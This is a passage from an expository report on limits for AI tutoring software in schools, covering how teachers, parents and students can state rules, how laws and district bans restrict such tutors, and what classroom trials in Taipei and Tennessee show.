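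Pisan tries to keep students from leaving by counting unnecessary refusals as failures and having the tutor rewrite a reply instead of blocking it. How much leaving matters depends on what students would have done without the tutor. Suppose six in 16 students switched to a plain chatbot and each lost 5.4 points on the exam, as in Turkey, while the rest lost nothing. The average loss would be about two points, less than if everyone had used the plain chatbot. The restricted tutor would be worse than no tutor only if its refusals drove students to a chatbot they would not otherwise have used.

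## How teachers, parents and students can state what is forbidden

Designers and researchers wrote most of the rules described so far, but teachers, parents and students know things that the software has no record of. A teacher knows that the class has a test on Friday, or that a student needs extra time because of a disability. A parent may know that timed exercises make their child cry at home. Only the student knows whether a slow answer came from confusion or a bad night's sleep. Any of them could turn this knowledge into a rule for the tutor if they can state it in a form the software can follow.

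### What teachers, students and parents asked for

Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019), in *Designing for Complementarity*, worked with ten middle school teachers and 14 students from two large US cities, most of whom had used tutoring software such as ALEKS or Cognitive Tutor. Four of them helped invent classroom tools, and the other 20 rated the ideas and added new ones, bringing the total to 24.

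Teachers liked the idea of live alerts about frustration and misbehaviour, but students found alerts about their emotions creepy. The idea students rated highest was a tutor that asks permission before it shares such information, and teachers generally agreed that it should ask before sharing emotions. But neither group wanted students to be able to hide all their data. Both liked a private signal for help that only the teacher could see, and both disliked automatic motivational messages for frustrated students. Students preferred to hear encouragement from a person, which is another reason to cap how much a tutor gives.

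More recent studies found that students want some control but not all of it. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), students wanted a say in what they worked on, but several doubted that they would choose well. A 12-year-old expected many students to pick easier work to get more free time. In *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026), middle school students designed an AI partner for mathematics. They asked for simple controls over pace and the amount of help, and for hints before answers.

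Parents' wishes are harder to write as general rules, because a parent can recognise a bad reply to a child's question without being able to describe all such replies in advance. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, including one in which the child asks about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better. Parents wanted the reply to suit the child's age and the family's values, and most wanted an alert when a child raised a worrying topic.

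### One rule in full

Suppose a teacher tells the tutoring system, "Do not keep my student on one skill for more than 15 problems." A colleague would understand this immediately, but a programmer would need to settle six questions before implementing it.

| Part of the rule | A possible definition |
|---|---|
| Count | Problems on the skill that the student has finished or abandoned, added up over all sessions |
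| Trigger | The count reaches 15, whatever the estimated mastery |
| Forbidden action | Setting another problem that practises the skill |
| Fallback action | A private call to the teacher, with review or unrelated topics until the teacher comes |
| Log entry | The student, skill, date, 15 results and estimated mastery, what the tutor did next, and who lifted the rule and why |
| Who may lift it | The teacher, for up to five more problems at a time |

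In a rule that limits a student to 15 problems per skill, the count is the part most likely to go wrong. If the count restarted every day, the student could do 15 problems on Monday and 15 more on Tuesday. The count also depends on how the designer divides the subject into skills. If an update split factorising into four narrower skills, the student could do 60 problems without breaking the rule, so the school has to keep the list of skills fixed as well as the number. A strict count would also block review a month later, unless the teacher set a separate allowance for it.

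The trigger uses only the count, so the tutor does not have to infer whether the student is frustrated. Students did not want it to report their frustration without permission.

The rule would mainly stop slow learners. With Doroudi and Brunskill's learning rates, 46% of slow learners would still lack a skill after 15 tasks, compared with fewer than 1% of fast learners. Stopping does not teach the skill, so the benefit depends on what the teacher does next. The teacher can see from the log whether the same student or skill keeps triggering the rule.

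### Five ways to state it

The teacher could try to express this rule in several forms, which differ in how much the software has to guess.

| Form | The 15-problem rule in this form | What the software can check | What it must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a feature | Remove the skill from the course | Whether the feature is off | Nothing |
| Setting a threshold | Maximum problems per skill = 15 | The count | Whether the skill labels are right |
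| Labelling past outcomes | Mark records with more than 15 problems as unacceptable | How often such records occurred | How often they would occur under a new policy |
| Plain language | The teacher's own sentence | Nothing, until someone turns it into a count | What "keep" and "one skill" mean |
| Correcting the learner model | Mark the skill as known after 15 problems | That the estimate changed | Whether the student knows the skill |

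**Switching off a feature** is exact but crude, since preventing a 16th problem this way would also remove the first 15. Most of the controls that companies offer parents for chatbots work this way. According to Driscoll and colleagues, Google Family Link turns the Gemini chatbot on or off, Apple's Screen Time can block Apple's AI features and its ChatGPT extension, and Microsoft Family Safety can block Copilot. Amazon's Alexa+ Kids also lets parents restrict content and time. These are consumer products, and none of the listed controls lets parents restrict a particular skill or limit the number of problems. School authorities also use off switches. Los Angeles has restricted particular AI features in Google Classroom, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026).

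**A threshold** suits the 15-problem rule best, because the software only has to compare two numbers. Choosing the limit is difficult, so before the teacher confirms it, the software could show how many of last year's students would have reached it.

A slider may guarantee much less than a threshold, even though the two look similar. *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 teachers sliders for six kinds of tutoring move, including hints, feedback and direct explanation. Each slider makes one kind of move more likely by changing the language model's internal activity as it writes. The teachers adjusted a conversation with a simulated student until they were satisfied, and 73.3% preferred it to one with every slider off. That comparison favours the sliders, since the teachers had tuned only one of the two conversations. Turning "direct explanation" down to zero only removes the extra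 push toward explaining, so the model can still explain.

**Labelling past outcomes** helps when people can recognise a bad result but cannot define it. A teacher could mark a student's week as unacceptable because the student gave up, without saying which numbers show this. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, explains how such labels can become a probabilistic constraint. If U is an outcome labelled unacceptable, the training method must satisfy

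Pr( Pr(U | new policy) ≤ Pr(U | current policy) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose each of last year's records covers one student and one skill, and 12% of them show the student doing more than 15 problems. With δ = 0.05, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that raises this rate above 12%. The school can set its own limit instead, such as 2%. A limit of zero is not useful, because even 1,000 independent records with no violations are consistent with a true rate of 0.3%. Labels can therefore make long runs of practice rarer, but they cannot guarantee that a particular student stops at 15 problems.

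Teachers can state what is forbidden most easily in **plain language**, but rules in this form are the hardest to enforce. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 middle school teachers about an hour to build and test their own classroom chatbots. Teachers typed a purpose and a set of rules, which the software inserted into the language model's instructions. About half included limits, such as not giving direct answers or not discussing other topics.

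| What the researchers checked | Chatbots that passed |
|---|---|
| Answered the message | 24 of 27 (88.9%) |
| Kept to the requested character and tone | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |
| Followed the teacher's rules | 19 of 27 (70.4%) |
| Served the teacher's purpose | 16 of 27 (59.3%) |

These pass rates overstate how reliably the chatbots would follow a hard constraint. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 4, and a 3 counted as a pass even though it meant the reply followed most but not all of the rules. The messages also came from teachers trying out their own chatbots, and students who want an answer would push harder. One teacher found that one model obeyed an instruction not to give the answer, while another model with the same instruction gave it.

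A safer design would turn the teacher's sentence into a count and a limit, show these to the teacher for approval, and enforce them with ordinary code. *ELEVATE* (2026), a research project on virtual tutors, does part of this. Its server turns teachers' settings, such as hints only or full solutions, into prompt templates and rules, so the settings do not depend on how a student words a request. Any instruction left in the prompt still depends on the language model following it.

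**Correcting the learner model** makes sense when the estimate is wrong, for example because the student learned the skill on paper. With the BKT numbers from the earlier example, an estimate that the teacher sets to 0.99 falls to 0.966 after one wrong answer and 0.890 after two, so the tutor soon resumes practice if the teacher was mistaken. If the teacher sets it to exactly 1, wrong answers never lower it. Corrections are unsuitable for the 15-problem rule, because if the teacher marks factorising as known to end the practice, the prerequisite rule opens quadratic equations to a student who cannot factorise.

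Students in the study by Holstein and colleagues liked the idea of a teacher settling disputes about the software's estimates of their skills. This was one of the ideas teachers liked least, because it would take time and set them against the software in front of the student. Some teachers suggested a short quiz on the disputed skill instead.

### When the rules leave nothing to do

Several rules together can forbid every task, as in the earlier example with three skills. The people who set them may not know about each other's rules. Suppose the student has done 15 problems on factorising without mastering it, and the tutor has four activities left.

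| Activity | Rule that forbids it | Who set the rule | Likely cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another factorising problem | No more than 15 problems on a skill | Teacher | More practice of a kind that has not worked |
| Timed drill on linear equations | No timed drills | Parent | Distress that the software cannot see |
| First lesson on inequalities | No new topics before Friday's test | Teacher | Less time to prepare for the test |
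| Quadratic equation | Factorising comes first | Designer | Work the student is not ready for |

People have to set an order of precedence in advance, because the software cannot work out from the rules alone which one should give way. In this example, the ban on new topics seems the least harmful to break, since the student would merely start inequalities a few days early, but that depends on the class. If Friday's test determines next year's placement, the teacher may prefer five more factorising problems.

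Precedence cannot resolve every conflict, because some rules should never give way. If the school treated all four rules as fixed, the tutor would need a fallback that none of them forbids, such as calling the teacher and giving the student an untimed worksheet that the teacher has prepared. The tutor would still need an order of precedence, because without one it would call the teacher for every minor clash.

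Software can find many of these conflicts before a lesson. Whenever someone adds a rule, the software can list the activities still open to each student and warn the teacher about students who have none. It has to repeat this check after each student answer. Conflicts between probabilistic constraints are harder to find because a Seldonian algorithm does not report why it found no solution, which UMass lists as an open problem.

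### Who should prevail

The usual argument for letting teachers state what is forbidden is that they are responsible for the whole class and can see what happens away from the screen. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, for example, a human tutor described overriding the AI when students became frustrated. But teachers also have to keep a class on schedule. Holstein and colleagues note that teachers often push students ahead before they have mastered a skill, even though the teachers know this may harm learning.

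Parents have a stronger claim than teachers to set a rule when it depends on knowledge of their child. For example, a parent may ban timed drills because they make the child cry at home, and a teacher who has never seen this is badly placed to lift the ban. But a teacher could hardly run a lesson if 25 families each set their own rules about the order of topics. Parents' rules could therefore cover how their own child works and leave the class plan to the teacher. Where the law gives a family the right to refuse something, that refusal has to take priority.

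Students may object to a rule meant to protect them. A student who feels close to understanding factorising, for example, may want to continue past a limit of 15 problems. In Holstein and colleagues' study, students wanted a tutor to suggest asking for help when they were stuck, and to alert the teacher only if they ignored the suggestion and stayed stuck for several minutes. Some teachers wanted to know immediately, because the student's own efforts had not been working. Participants from both groups proposed a compromise in which the tutor immediately alerts the teacher that it suggested help and the student chose to carry on.

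The 15-problem rule could work the same way. The student would ask for five more problems, the tutor would allow them once and inform the teacher, and the teacher could step in. This would change the earlier definition, under which only the teacher could lift the rule. For one of Doroudi and Brunskill's slow learners, five more tasks give only a 23% chance of learning the skill, but the student's own sense of how close they are may be more accurate than the model's estimate. Students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) preferred support that interrupts little and leaves them in charge. The paper gives this as a reason for a tutor to step in more only when students are not managing by themselves.

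Letting students decide everything would be risky. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026) warns that students with full control may feel overwhelmed, or may loosen the limits until they get something close to the answer. Full control by the instructor or the system, however, can frustrate students. Requests to keep trying also deserve more trust than requests for easier work, which students themselves expect their classmates to abuse.

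*Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier research that control should depend on the decision and on the people it affects, which argues against ranking teachers, parents and students in the same order for every rule. In the example above, the parent could decide about timed drills, the teacher could decide about new topics and prerequisites, and the student could extend practice once. These studies mostly report what people said they wanted and did not compare such arrangements in classrooms.

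### What the polls and open letters add

Polls from 2026 show broad support for limits on technology in US schools, though they did not cover the rules inside tutoring software. In *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*, Vilcarino (2026) reports a February poll of 1,511 public school parents for the National Parents Union, an advocacy group. Eight in ten wanted more guardrails on AI for their children.

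The National Parents Union's *May 2026 Survey Topline* (2026) reports the group's poll of another 1,527 parents around the end of May. Three-quarters wanted schools to set a daily limit on screen time for learning. But 74% also thought their child's school used computers and tablets about the right amount, so at least 49% must have held both views. These parents may want a limit more to prevent future increases than to reduce current use. Those who wanted a limit disagreed about its size, with 23% choosing one hour, 26% two hours and 21% three.

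In the same poll, which asked about chatbots in general, 84% wanted a law requiring chatbots to let parents limit the topics they discuss with a child, and 83% wanted parents to be able to read the conversations. The teachers and students whom Holstein and colleagues asked mostly rejected letting parents monitor classrooms live, partly because others might take the data out of context. But parents can set rules without watching lessons, since software can enforce a ban on timed drills, for example, without sending any classroom data home.

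Voters also favour government rules. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* (2026) reports a May Morning Consult poll of 2,002 registered voters. Given three options, 49% wanted the government to limit technology and AI in classrooms to a minimum, 28% wanted schools to embrace proven tools under government standards, and 23% wanted schools to decide for themselves. The think tank combines the first two groups to report that 77% want government rules, but these voters disagree about how much technology schools should use. Support for rules was similar among Republicans (80%) and Democrats (76%).

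The most restrictive proposal, pausing the introduction of AI into schools, also had majority support. In a July YouGov poll of 2,000 parents of school-age children, 75% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, the Institute for Family Studies reports. The published figures include no undecided parents, so those who were unsure may have had to pick a side. In the National Parents Union's poll, 62% of parents thought it important for their child's school to work out how to use AI to support education. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but some parents may want schools to delay AI without rejecting it.

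*Schools and Edtech Providers Must Work Together* (Vereb, 2026) describes a US Department of Education forum where educators and companies wrote open letters setting out their requests. Vereb, an elementary school principal in Virginia, was one of nearly 100 participants. Education leaders asked companies to show that their tools work, train teachers to use them, make them accessible to students with different needs, help close gaps in access to devices and the internet, and protect data. Companies asked schools for clear learning goals, help implementing the tools, staff expertise and honest feedback.

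Vereb's summary mentions no request that teachers or families be able to set limits on what the software does. The companies' request for feedback comes closest. From a log of the skills on which students most often reach the 15-problem limit, a company would learn where its lessons are failing.

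## Limits set by law and by school authorities

Legislators, regulators and school authorities set rules for every product in a country or district, while teachers and parents can set them for one class or one child. Some of the rules set by law or by school authorities restrict specific actions by the software, such as guessing a student's emotions. Some limit the data it may use, and others give duties to the people who build, buy and run it.

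Software can enforce a rule directly if the rule depends on something the software records, such as a date, a setting or a count. If the rule depends on a word like "necessary" or "genuine", an auditor has to judge whether a product complies.

| Rule | What it binds | Status in December 2026 | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions in education | An action | Binding since February 2025 | Software can leave the feature out, but an auditor must check complex models |
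| England's standards for generative AI | Actions, data and process | Guidance, updated in January 2026 | Partly by software |
| US children's privacy rule (COPPA) | Data | Binding, with the main deadline for new duties in April 2026 | Software can check consent and delete old data, but an auditor judges what is necessary |
| US student records law (FERPA) | Data | Binding on schools that receive federal education funds | Software can restrict access, but an auditor judges the purpose |
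| EU duties for high-risk educational AI | Process | Apply from December 2027 | Mostly by an auditor |
| New York and Los Angeles moratoria | An action | In force for the 2026–27 school year | By software filters, with gaps |

### Guessing a student's emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

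The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban on inferring emotions to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. A tutoring system may not use a webcam to guess that a student is bored, but it may still estimate frustration from the words of a typed message or a run of wrong answers. The guidelines do not bind courts, which could read the ban more widely.

A designer can comply by giving the tutor no access to the camera. A tutor that listens to a child read aloud is harder to check. It needs the voice to detect reading errors, so an auditor would have to test whether it also responds to the child's tone.

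The Act also bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour, but only where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A tutor that gives too much encouragement would probably not meet that condition.

### England's standards for generative AI

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England, covers how a tutor should behave in much more detail. In January 2026, the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

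The department expects a product to withhold final answers, full solutions and complete worked examples by default, so that it doesn't do the student's thinking. The product should start with hints or partial steps, ask the student for input, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching from coaching to a mode that gives solutions more freely should take extra effort or a teacher's approval. Exceptions should be limited to specific cases, such as reviewing what the student already knows. The rule in *SHAPE* makes a similar exception for mastered material.

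In a speech about the standards, the education secretary said that learning happens when pupils make a genuine effort before they get help (Department for Education). The Turkish experiment gives this view limited support. The default against worked examples is more doubtful, because a beginner may have little to attempt before seeing one. The instructors who used the logic tutor Deep Thought required at least one worked example in every level.

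To prevent emotional dependence, products should not try to build a personal relationship with the student. They should avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or avatars that suggest a person, except in clearly marked role-play for a lesson. They should remind students that AI cannot replace human relationships, watch for signs of dependence such as repeated greetings or reluctance to end sessions, and notify the school's safeguarding lead of worrying patterns.

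The section on manipulation rules out flattery, guilt, pressure to conform and threats of loss. It also rules out interactions designed to prolong use for engagement or revenue, and advertising mixed with teaching. A low-stakes completion badge is acceptable. The section does not mention streaks, but a warning that a child is about to lose a 100-day streak might count as a threat of loss.

| Standard | What software can enforce | What a person has to judge |
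|---|---|---|
| No full solution before a genuine attempt | The solution stays locked until the student submits something | Whether the attempt was genuine |
| Hints before more detail | The order in which levels of help open | Whether an early hint gives the answer away |
| A time limit the student cannot bypass | The session ends and stays locked until a teacher or administrator resets it | Whether the limit suits the student |
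| No flattery or pressure | A block on listed phrases | Whether a newly written sentence flatters or presses the student |
| No design that prolongs use for engagement | A cap on notifications | Which measures the company uses to train and compare versions |

The time limit comes closest of these to a complete hard constraint because it has a trigger, a forbidden action and a fallback, and a teacher who overrides it must record a reason. Checking compliance with the standard on prolonged use requires an auditor with access to the company's own records, because a transcript could not show that a tutor was rewarded for session length.

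The monitoring standards conflict with the aim of collecting little data. Teachers should receive figures on how long each student uses the product, how often the student asks it to do their work, and how emotionally engaged the student is, but the product should store only the minimum needed for monitoring and safeguarding. The department tries to limit the intrusion by asking that reports on personal engagement not reveal what the student wrote.

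The department publishes these standards as guidance for developers and suppliers, so they are not legally binding by themselves, and they mostly use "should" and "we expect". Some of the laws they cite are binding, including the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act, and a school could make the other standards enforceable by writing them into a contract. The standards cover only generative AI, so they do not apply to a tutor that uses Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) and a reward based on engagement if it has no generative model.

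When the update came out, Davies suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet the standards (*Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, 2026). Developers may also find the standards hard to interpret. The department is working with researchers to collect practical examples of what they mean, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*.

### What student data a tutor may use

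In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services aimed at children under 13 and services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from children that young. Companies generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission has long accepted a school's consent in place of the parent's if the company uses the data only for education.

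The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to meet most of the new duties. Companies now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission does not regard disclosure to train AI as integral. Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely, and the definition of personal information now includes voiceprints and other biometric identifiers.

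The commission left two proposals out of the amended rule. One would have restricted the use of children's data for notifications that encourage more use, which is directly relevant to practice reminders. The other would have written the practice of school consent into the rule.

Software can block account creation until consent is recorded and delete records on a set date, but it cannot determine how long the company reasonably needs them. That choice affects fairness, because a school may need several years of records to test a policy's effect on a small group of students. A strict deletion date would protect those students' privacy but make it harder to show that a new policy does not harm them. The European Union has recently eased a related conflict by extending the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias in some AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

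In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of collecting children's data without proper consent, using it for advertising, and leaving schools to handle the company's legal duties. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the government suspended because Edmodo could not pay. It also barred Edmodo from requiring students to provide more data than an activity needs, and ordered the company to delete any models and algorithms built with the unlawfully collected data. For an adaptive tutor, such an order could mean losing both the learner model and the policy that chooses tasks, even if the tutor had never chosen a forbidden task.

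The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 law, generally requires schools that receive federal education funds to get a parent's consent before disclosing a student's records. A school may share records with a software company without consent if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records.

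FERPA also lets parents inspect their child's records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. A mastery estimate stored under a student's name probably counts as such a record, so a family could use this right to challenge it. But families cannot sue under FERPA. The Education Department enforces it, mainly through its power to withhold federal funding.

Default settings can matter as much as these laws. Common Sense Media reports that Google is introducing personalised recommendations in Search that use students' saved activity and location data and are on by default. Administrators can control the recommendations for students under 18, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. Google does not expect to launch them until 2027 for schools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria.

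### Europe's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes some educational software as high-risk, including AI that assesses what level of education a person should receive and AI that evaluates learning outcomes, even if it uses the results only to steer the student's learning. An adaptive tutor that estimates mastery and chooses the next task seems to fit this last description. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, and a tutor that keeps a learner model for each student probably profiles them.

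Developers of high-risk systems will have to assess risks, check the quality of their data, document the system, keep automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, including in education (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The ban on inferring emotions already applies.

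The high-risk duties do not set a mastery threshold or a maximum number of tasks. A company could set its threshold at 0.80 or 0.98 and comply either way, provided it had assessed and managed the risks. Software can keep the required logs, but an auditor has to judge whether the oversight works. For example, a teacher might have a button to overrule the tutor but no time to review its decisions.

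### District bans in the United States

US school authorities have acted faster than the European Union, and with blunter rules. In September 2026, the two largest districts barred students from using generative AI for the school year. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that local groups of parents, teachers and community members had pushed for the bans. Public concerns included student data, well-being and whether AI improves learning.

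New York's moratorium covers children from age two to eighth grade. That is nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the district's students (Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). The Los Angeles restriction covers all students. Before the restriction, students aged 13 or older could use approved tools after a course on digital citizenship and a review of the district's policy (Merod (2026), in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). Both districts also limited screen time or classroom computer use.

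Stateline's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026) reports that smaller districts in five other states restrict chatbots, though some let students use approved tools while a teacher supervises. In Chicago, about half the school board candidates signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium. A Nevada measure reported by Schwartz forbids school counsellors and health workers to use AI in their services to students.

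The two large moratoria apply to generative AI, so they seem to allow a tutor built on BKT and a fixed list of problems but not a language-model tutor, even one that withholds answers. They restrict tutors based on how the software works rather than how it affects students' learning.

Blocking a chatbot's website is simple, but Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that a complete ban on generative AI is technically very difficult because developers keep adding it to other digital tools. In an earlier attempt, New York restricted ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022 but dropped the restriction within months.

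### The dispute over Google Search

Google Search shows AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results, and has a chatbot-style AI Mode. Common Sense Media tested these features on 180 homework assignments, and they completed every assignment. The group reported that no parent, administrator or student could turn the features off.

In August 2026, Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many school students, though administrators could turn it off. After an outcry, Google announced on 3 November that its AI tools and Search will both be off by default for school students from early 2027. Administrators can turn them back on, but a school that blocks the AI tools will also lose Search. Google says this is because AI is now part of the search technology, Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI*.

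A district therefore has no official setting that keeps ordinary search results and removes AI answers. It can accept both, give up both, or try to remove the AI answers itself. Fairfax County in Virginia had already built a browser plug-in that hides them from students. Niles Community Schools in Michigan published a similar tool for any school to use. The day after Google's announcement, the filtering company Securly said its product now blocked both AI features.

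These tools work like a filter on a finished reply. They depend on recognising AI answers on a page that Google controls and, according to the Niles instructions, changes often. After each change, the AI answers could reappear until someone updates the tool. A school could detect this quickly by running a few test searches from a student account every morning.

New York City's mayor accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools, and Senator Ed Markey asked the company to reverse the policy. Some education nonprofits thought Google had finally given districts the off switch they had asked for but had explained it badly. Securly's chief executive was surprised by the size of the reaction, because filtering companies have spent decades adapting search tools for schools.

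By 1 December, Google's policy had not taken effect. Los Angeles had disabled AI Overviews, reportedly with another company's app (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). Chicago was blocking generative AI on student accounts despite Google's terms, according to CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account*. Rubin cites a report that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines.

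The same problem could arise with a tutor. If a supplier added a chatbot to its mathematics software and offered no way to turn it off separately, a school that objected would have to stop using the exercises too. Patricia Burch, an education professor quoted by Rubin, argues that the important decisions come earlier, in product design and contracts. A contract could require a separate off switch for each new feature and advance notice before any default changes, though a small district has less power than New York to demand such terms.

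### The case against broad bans

A broad ban on generative AI blocks useful products along with harmful ones. In the Turkish experiment, only the plain chatbot lowered exam scores, but a ban would remove the restricted tutor too. A ban also makes better versions harder to test in schools. Students can still use chatbots at home, where plain ones are easier to find than ones that withhold answers.

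On the other hand, a one-year pause does little harm if the products do not improve learning, and the restricted tutor had almost no effect on exam results. A ban is also easier to explain and check than a rule about genuine attempts. The moratoria are too recent for their effect on learning to be known.

Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, argues that bans can also spread to software they were not meant for. *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (Casap, 2026) uses Amira, a reading screener in New Mexico, as its main example. Young children read aloud, and the software flags hesitations and errors so that teachers can help early. Amira is not a chatbot, and the New York and Los Angeles moratoria did not cause the dispute over it. Casap worries that parents and officials will reject anything called AI.

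New Mexico at first required districts to use the Amira screener three times a year from kindergarten to second grade. Parents objected, mainly over privacy, and districts may now opt out. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused use of the screener over concerns that the company was using children's voice recordings to train commercial products. Thirty-five state lawmakers asked what happens to the recordings.

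Casap cites state figures as evidence that the screener works. It flagged 16.7% of first-graders as showing signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates, while the previous screener flagged 45%. If the true rate in New Mexico is about 17%, at least six in ten of the old screener's flags were false alarms. Casap says many of the wrongly flagged children did not speak English as their first language.

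The lower rate does not show that Amira flags the right children. Suppose 100 of 600 first-graders have dyslexia. A screener that flagged 100 children at random would match the national rate but find only about 17 of the children with dyslexia. To measure accuracy, specialists would have to assess a sample of both flagged and unflagged children, including children with accents or speech differences, whom speech recognition sometimes misjudges. The settled research on phonics, which Casap also cites, supports a way of teaching reading, not a particular screener.

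A rule on recordings would address the parents' main objection without removing the screener. It could forbid the company to use children's voices for commercial training and require it to delete each recording after scoring. Software can delete the recordings on schedule, but an auditor would have to confirm that the company had not added a copy to a training set. Deletion would also leave specialists with no recording to check if a family disputed a result.

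## What trials and usage data from schools show

A district can forbid a tutor to do something without knowing whether the ban helps students learn. Simulations cannot show whether it does, because simulated students learn in whatever way the researchers assume. Studies in schools could, but they usually compare a whole product with other teaching. How much a study shows about a ban depends on what the researchers compared, which students they counted, what they measured, and whether some students used the same tutor without the ban.

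### Adaptive problem order in Taipei

The trial of the Python tutor in Taipei is one of the longest and largest tests of adaptive task choice in a tutor with a chatbot. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student at ten high schools to one of two versions. One version chose the difficulty of each problem based on its estimate of the student's skill, while the other presented problems in a fixed order from easy to hard within each module. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot. After five months, students took a written exam in person without digital devices, and outside graders marked it.

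The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students enrolled. The researchers excluded students who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a course that differed too much from the standard one. The two groups lost students at similar rates, so the comparison is probably fair, but it provides little evidence about the quarter who were excluded.

The adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher on the exam, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.28. A trial with about 385 students in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of around 0.2 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Significant results from trials with less than 80% power tend to overstate the effect, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller than 0.15 SD.

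Chung and colleagues convert the gain into six to nine months of schooling by dividing it by 0.20 to 0.30 SD, the amount students in strong school systems gain in a year. Those yearly gains do not come from a first course in Python, where beginners can improve quickly. Chung acknowledged that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", according to The Hechinger Report.

| Students | Gain from the adaptive order | Statistically significant |
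|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.215 SD | Yes |
| Students who already knew some Python | 0.008 SD | No |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 SD | Yes |
| More selective schools | 0.039 SD | No |

The gain seems to have gone mainly to beginners, who made up 53% of the students. This would make sense if a fixed order suits the middle of the class and leaves beginners behind. But a significant result in one group and none in another does not prove that the groups differ. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gain was 0.21 SD larger for beginners than for the others, with a 95% range from −0.06 to 0.48.

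Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on them, made more attempts, and had conversations with the chatbot that a language model rated as more productive. Chung and colleagues estimated that greater engagement explained nearly all of the exam gain. Extra time accounted for 0.185 SD, leaving a direct effect close to zero (−0.03), and extra attempts accounted for 0.149 SD.

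This analysis is weaker than the trial because the researchers could not randomise how long students worked. An unmeasured factor that moderately affected both working time and exam scores could overturn its result. The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. The researchers argue from an earlier pilot that difficulty does not explain the gain, but the pilot analysis had only 28 students.

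Nor does the result support rewarding a tutor for engagement. The Taipei software chose problems for predicted performance, and greater engagement followed.

Several rules applied to both groups. Students took the modules in a fixed order, had to solve each problem before getting the next, and could not copy or paste. In each module, they had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems, which fixed the difficulty of six of the usual 15. The chatbot was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The trial therefore tested how well software chooses within these limits. It cannot show whether the limits helped, because every student worked under them.

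### A trial that switched a rule on and off

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised a rule for when students could leave an exercise. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8, at 20 schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used the mathematics platform NUMI for one class period in March 2026. Half had to watch at least a minute of video and then get three right answers in a row before they could leave an exercise. The other half could move on much sooner, whatever their answers.

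Separately, the researchers gave half the students an AI tutor that withheld answers and led them through their mistakes step by step. The rest saw a worked solution after each mistake. About a week later, all students took a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not.

The table shows what the three-in-a-row rule changed for students without the AI tutor. The first four rows refer to the first exercise.

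| Measure | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Questions completed | 4.6 more |
| Right answers | 1.2 more |
| Time spent | 6.7 minutes more |
| Students who got three right in a row | 28.7 percentage points more |
| Score on the later test | No detectable change |

The later test showed no benefit from the rule, although the platform's own records had made it look very successful. Practice itself did help students with neither the rule nor the AI tutor, who did about five percentage points better on practised questions than on unpractised ones. But students got only about a quarter of the extra questions right, so much of the added practice consisted of mistakes. Some students may also have reached three correct answers in a row through luck or by getting used to very similar questions.

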